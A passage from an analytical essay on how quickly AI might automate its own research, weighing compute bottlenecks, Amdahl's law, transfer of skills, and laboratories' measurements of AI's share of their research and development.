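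They also tested whether more thinking can replace some of the computing. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to stop an experiment that was going badly. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and it cost about 50% more to run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect, but efficiency also rose across the three ordinary settings for how much the model thinks.

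These problems are small, so computing is a minor part of their cost. An attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, mostly for the expert's time, with only about $100 for 40 hours of chip time. AI removes almost all the expense of the expert's time, and an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Computing is a much larger part of the cost of training leading models, so cheaper researchers help less there unless they also need fewer or smaller experiments.

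Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if computing is scarce and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human's, a laboratory should run no copies of it, since each of its experiments would displace one at least as good. This assumes that the best researcher has enough good ideas to use all the computing. Real laboratories divide their computing among many people of varying ability, so AI could raise the average quality of experiments well before it surpassed the best person there. Even so, if computing is scarce, a million AI researchers of ordinary ability might speed up research far less than one would expect from their number.

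### Whether more researchers can make up for too few chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If laboratories respond by using 1% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 1, and if they use 2% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing caps the speed of progress, however many researchers the laboratory adds and however fast they think.

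Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. From these changes they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for computing.

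But leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu replaced a laboratory's total computing with the number of these large experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments. So the same data suggest that computing either hardly limits AI research or limits it almost completely, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

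The estimate near zero relies on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what it used for training, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and without such changes it is hard to learn how laboratories trade researchers against large experiments. Their ratio also differs greatly from the 90% for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024, though the two figures may not count the same things.

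Work from September 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. They note that if experiments must grow in proportion to leading models, the available data are evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. They add that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

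Tom Davidson makes the case that computing limits would matter only late, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might change with advanced AI, and by a software intelligence explosion it means progress in AI algorithms that keeps accelerating without new hardware. Davidson begins with the standard formula that economists use for such questions, giving labour and computing equal weight. If computing stays fixed and the elasticity σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can speed up progress only by a factor of

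2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this ceiling and also what the same formula implies for smaller increases in labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 316 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI pointed out that an estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If that applied to AI research, progress could never become more than about six times as fast as today. Davidson thinks the true value most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, 100 times the labour would make progress 6 to 10 times as fast, so the exact value hardly matters at first. With 1,000 times the labour, the speed-up would range from about 10 to 32, so the early stage is a little less safe from a computing limit than Davidson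 suggests. With 100,000 times the labour, the range is 20 to 316, and the limit could make an enormous difference.

He expects a higher elasticity than in manufacturing for several reasons. Economists estimate it from changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, and nobody has tested the formula over the huge range that AI might cover. Their estimates also describe adding workers, not making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a laboratory would progress if everyone there were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* suggests looking beyond this formula altogether, partly because Whitfill and Wu's estimates from it are unstable.

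A sceptic can reply that more small experiments won't help if the useful ones have to be close to the size of the leading models. Davidson answers that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving at a steady rate.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken this answer. If most of the gain in efficiency came from using a few designs at ever larger scale, progress could look steady even while researchers discovered little new, because much of it came from growth in computing. In a software intelligence explosion, computing would stay fixed and that source of progress would stop. Davidson's argument is thus strongest for improvements that help models of every size, and weaker for those that depend on scale, which may have mattered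 most. Davidson himself isn't confident in the argument, and puts the chance of a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%.

### Waiting for the answer

Some delays remain even if a laboratory has plenty of chips. A larger cluster lets researchers try more ideas at once, but they still need to see one result before they can sensibly choose the next experiment. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 196 rounds had required a three-month training run, its training would have taken 49 years instead of three days.

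Most research doesn't require a new leading model for every step. Chan and colleagues note that a laboratory can keep improving one model with further training, and that more efficient methods shorten the time needed to reach a given level, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go. If neither goes far, an AI that designed its successor in an afternoon would still have to wait months to find out whether the design was good.

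Short experiments may also miss what matters most. Chen and colleagues could try so many methods because half an hour of training was enough to show an effect. They expect some harder faults to appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, and they expect that measuring those faults reliably will take many such runs. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. That would be a problem for plans that rely on AI of roughly human ability to make stronger AI safe, because AI might quickly pass humans at making models more capable before safety experiments have produced results.

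Learning whether a whole research direction was right can take even longer. Kaplan's 2020 recommendation fitted his experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues published the correction two years later. A laboratory that followed Kaplan's recommendation in the meantime trained models that were too large for the amount of training text. Training an AI to make such decisions would yield one result after two years, for a choice that may not come up again in the same form.

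Running a company is a more extreme example. An AI that learned to do this the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go would have to run a real business for several years in each trial, at the cost of a start-up, while people watched to make sure it did nothing illegal or harmful. If the business failed, the AI couldn't tell from the failure which of its many decisions was to blame, or how much was bad luck. AlphaGo Zero faced a similar difficulty within each game, but it could average over millions of games. People learn to run companies with far fewer attempts, using skills from earlier work. But they also need experience to know which skill a situation calls for, and they gain much of that experience slowly.

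The delay may be less of an obstacle if AI can learn from records of what people have done. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. Data is also easier to collect for AI research than for most jobs, since an agent can change a training program and see a first result within the hour. The agent has the least data for choosing a research direction for the next few years, because people have made few such choices and the results of the latest ones aren't known yet.

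## Whether the slow parts of research will stay slow

AI improves quickly at the parts of a research project that a computer can score, but it is much weaker at the parts that have no score. How soon AI passes human researchers therefore depends on how much of their work has no score and how long that remains true.

### What one slow fifth costs

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, Amdahl's law. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it must run one step at a time. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

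1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, 80 for programming and tuning and 20 for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the programming and tuning 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up (s) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
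|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is 100 times faster at the scored work, making it even faster adds very little. At s = 80%, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster raises the total speedup only from 4.8 to 5.0. Raising s from 80% to 95% more than triples the total speedup. The dispute about whether the crossing will be slow or quick is therefore mostly about how fast s rises.

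If s rose steadily, research would speed up slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose AI is 100 times faster at whatever it can do, and s grows from zero by ten percentage points a year. Research would go about twice as fast after five years, nine times as fast after nine years, and 100 times as fast after ten. A small speed-up today is therefore only weak evidence that full automation is far off. A high s is also only weak evidence that it is near, because the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate.

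The law assumes that the amount of slow work, which includes waiting for experiments, stays the same. It could shrink if agents try ideas in bulk instead of judging them beforehand. It could also grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the laboratory's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science because agents may soon produce ideas faster than anyone can check them.

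### Learning on the job

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. He and Cotra debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. One of their examples is an agent that books travel. It encounters the unusual cases it gets wrong only when it works for real customers, so its makers have to wait for those cases to come up, and customers don't like being test subjects. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle such cases without programmers always having to write a rule for each one, but he expects that it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks.

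Narayanan also stresses how much harm mistakes can do. A tool that searches the web and writes a report can get something wrong without much harm, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake can waste the user's money. He thinks this explains much of why report-writing tools became useful sooner.

This argument applies less to AI research than to most jobs, because the real organisation is the laboratory developing the agent. The laboratory can try an unfinished agent on its own projects and record everything that happens. Its staff are used to unreliable tools, and a failed experiment wastes only computing time. So the limit should matter least in AI research, the one field where passing human researchers quickly would speed up all the others.

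Narayanan's forecast is compatible with that. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and predicts that its effect on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra worries about a period of a few years in which companies use AI mainly to build better AI, and outsiders notice late. She pointed out that their questions were almost opposite. Narayanan was asking when AI will have reached even the most cautious employers, and she was asking where its effects will first become explosive. AI could pass human researchers in three years even if it takes thirty years to change how hospitals work.

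Narayanan said he would change his mind if developers, working mostly in a laboratory, produced an AI with a practical skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also change it if an agent did such a job reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Cotra then asked him to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding AI in charge of teams, purchasing decisions and large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

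### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published language models, described obstacles inside AI research itself in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025). He was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI research speeds up to 100 times its normal pace within a few years.

Lambert sees no sign that language models are following AlphaGo's path. He argues that the systems that went furthest beyond people trained in closed settings, where nothing outside the task mattered. AI research is not closed in this way. Some parts have a simple score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but he thinks those parts no longer hold progress back. In the rest, which is messier, researchers explore data, build up intuitions and commit to large training runs on a hunch.

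Lambert's best example comes from his own work on the Tülu 3 family of models. The team added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have reached it by steadily improving a score. But an agent that tried hundreds of data mixtures and saw a separate mathematics score for each would have hundreds of chances to find a similar improvement.

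Lambert also puts less weight on how quickly models master new tests. Once a test becomes popular, laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that is nearly identical to it, so a steep rise in scores partly reflects their spending. He argues that AI improves in the fields people concentrate on, and that each new field costs more than the last. He expects reinforcement learning in unfamiliar fields to resemble robotics, where progress has been slow and laborious. He also doubts that laboratories short of computing power will give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers.

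Later events have weakened part of this list. In 2025 Lambert could still cite the question of why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had made no discoveries, but by October 2026 models had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is the field of research closest to a closed system, though, so his central point still holds. His conclusion was milder than the word "brakes" suggests. He expected a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, and thought people and AI would do research together for at least the next few years.

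He proposed watching how companies divide their computing between research and serving customers. If extra computing used for research produced rapid progress, companies would put it there first. A falling share for research would support Lambert and a rising one would count against him, although a company short of revenue might have to serve its customers first either way.

### Greenblatt's trend

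Ryan Greenblatt, who also criticised MIRI's claim about how fast AI passes humans, makes a narrower argument in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He argues that companies had been improving their practice environments for reinforcement learning all along, so the existing trend already included the benefit. He was replying to some people who thought in 2025 that poor environments had held reinforcement learning back and that good ones would soon bring a jump. A trend that looks smooth is made up of many advances, most of which seemed enormous to the people who made them, and progress would have slowed without each new one.

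He gives a similar answer to the idea that AI will soon build its own environments. He says AI will help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He grants that this feedback loop could in principle accelerate progress, and that the trend could flatten.

Progress on Greenblatt's trend would not be slow by most standards. He extrapolated that within three years, by about 2028, AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. But he thought full automation of AI research in under three years was pretty unlikely if progress stayed on trend.

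The trend has since become steeper. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, so at that pace AI would go from 16 hours to a month of work in about 14 months, or around the summer of 2027, roughly a year earlier than Greenblatt's extrapolation.

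This counts against Greenblatt's expectation of steady progress, though it doesn't show that better environments were the cause. It is also weak evidence about work without a score, since he expected AI to do better on easily checked tasks than in real use. Even for the tasks it suits, the measure may soon stop being informative, because Mythos Preview was already near the longest tasks METR could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

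### Practice that carries over

Cotra's main question to Narayanan was about transfer, or whether a system could practise where data is plentiful, in games, programming and simulations, and then need much less practice where data is scarce. In her example, which used invented numbers, a model that had made ten million attempts at various video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer, instead of ten million.

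Such a saving would matter a great deal for research judgement. Each usable comparison of research proposals in TASTE took about an hour of expert time. At that rate, five experts working full-time could produce 10,000 comparisons in a year, but ten million would take 5,000 experts. A large laboratory could hire five experienced safety researchers but could not find 5,000. The saving could therefore make the slow parts of research trainable even if nobody ever found a way to score them automatically.

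The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Training on code has improved models at mathematics, but a computer can check answers in both. Models trained heavily on scored tasks still did little better than chance on TASTE. The Next Web describes a more encouraging experiment at Anthropic, which compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

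Choosing a next step is close to what Byrnes means by discernment, so this could be a sign that the ability grows without a score to train on. But Anthropic may have trained the newer model on records of its own researchers at work, which would be direct practice rather than transfer. A next step is also a much smaller decision than a research direction, and its consequences appear sooner.

Outsiders can rarely decide between such explanations, as Cotra pointed out, because they don't know what a model trained on. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language that was missing from its training data. Cotra knew of such an experiment but found it unsatisfying because its goal was well short of fluency. A clearer test would be to train a model only on scored problems and compare its judgement of research proposals before and after. If several generations of models keep improving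 on scored work while their judgement of proposals stays near chance, training on scored work probably doesn't transfer to judgement. If their judgement improves without any training aimed at it, Lambert's and Narayanan's arguments are much weaker.

### Turning research into scored problems

A laboratory can also raise s without any transfer, by writing tests for work that doesn't have them. Greenblatt estimated that a leading company could reasonably spend $1 billion on practice environments. That would buy ten million environments at $100 each (about the price of an hour of a decent software engineer's time), or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Someone has to decide what each environment should reward, and that work has no score. But people do it once per environment, and agents can then use the environment many times.

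Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind proposes using AlphaZero-style self-play to develop better programming models and new algorithms (*Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, 2026). Algorithms suit this approach because a computer can check that one works and count how many steps it takes. Schillings also says that producing code has become comparatively easy for AI, while designing large systems, understanding existing ones and planning remain difficult. These tasks are harder to score. For example, it may not be clear whether a large program is well designed until other people have to change it a year later.

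The new tests might also cover only the parts of research that were already easy to measure. Researchers would then spend a growing share of their time on everything else, and total progress would approach the ceiling in the last column of the table. It would be evidence for this if a laboratory kept buying environments and its agents mastered them, but its projects still took about as long as before.

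### One advance for every field

Cotra thinks the gaps in AI's abilities might close all at once. Cotra suspects that AI is below human level at one or two general abilities, in particular noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. A system that gained those abilities would become more reliable everywhere, including in research that has no score to measure progress. A reader of Lambert's post similarly suggested that someone might suddenly find a way to make training 1,000 times more data-efficient. Narayanan describes today's agents as capable but unreliable, which suggests instead a long effort to remove errors in one field after another.

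Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that massively broke the trend. One was training large neural networks, beginning with the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. The other, possibly, was pretraining language models on large amounts of text, beginning with GPT-1. That suggests one such advance every ten years, though he would accept anything from one every seven years to one every twenty. If they come at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%, or between 14% and 35% across his range of rates.

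These numbers are based on two events, and Greenblatt is unsure about one of them. He adds that a single breakthrough might not be enough to automate AI research, and it need not help unscored work more than other work. Still, a one-in-seven chance is high for anyone whose plans depend on having several years of AI at about the human level. This version of the argument is also the hardest to test, because most people expect no such breakthrough in any given year. Only a decade or more without one would count strongly against the argument.

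### What the laboratories measure

If s is what matters, the best place to look for it is inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that laboratories could publish. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

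*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. The scale, which comes from Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone. At the next level down, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude did nothing entirely alone, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

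Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, since a bias in the model could affect both the investigation and the rating. The sharp rise since February may also overstate how much the model improved. If Claude was already close to leading many of the tasks on which it was rated as collaborating, a modest improvement could have changed the rating on all of them within months.

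Even taken at face value, the 26% figure implies a small speed-up. If the work Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Collaboration saves time too. If the work Claude leads went ten times as fast, the roughly 64% that people share with it went one and a half times as fast, and the remaining 10% stayed the same, research overall would be about 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but the result fits Anthropic's judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *When AI builds itself* describes an eightfold rise in the code each engineer ships, so the volume of code is a poor measure of the speed of research.

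Google DeepMind's figures seem to suggest the opposite. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The laboratory uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

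Both of Google's statements can be true, because one is about the rate of progress and the other is about its sources. Suppose a laboratory used to improve its models by ten points a year, all from people's ideas, and now gains six points from people and four from AI. AI has become a major factor, but progress is no faster. Greenblatt's argument predicts this pattern, since a trend needs new sources of improvement to continue. The statements also cover different periods. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu may have had later work in mind. As head of a laboratory, he also has reasons to describe that work favourably.

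The figures on code are compatible too. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, while about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If both figures describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of them were mostly AI's work and also needed a person. Anthropic might count such a change as led by Claude or as a collaboration, depending on how much the person did. Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly, because the companies count different things by different rules and organise their work differently.

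Such percentages can also stay the same while the work behind them changes. Cotra discussed a proposal to track the share of real problems in public software projects that AI solves. She noted that once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will use it for all problems of that kind, leaving only the ones it can't solve. Similarly, people at Google might still be steering 88% of changes in two years, even if each change does ten times as much. A better measure of speed is how long a laboratory takes to make a given improvement with a given amount of computing.

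In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that observers at a workshop on automating AI research interpreted the growing use of AI in laboratories very differently. Some saw it as evidence that full automation was on the way, with a rapid acceleration to follow, and others saw it as one more software tool. An early direct test supports the second group for now. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) used InnovationEval, a new evaluation from Epoch AI, and concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

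METR, which had better access than most, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reviewed the automated research section of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure what to make of it.
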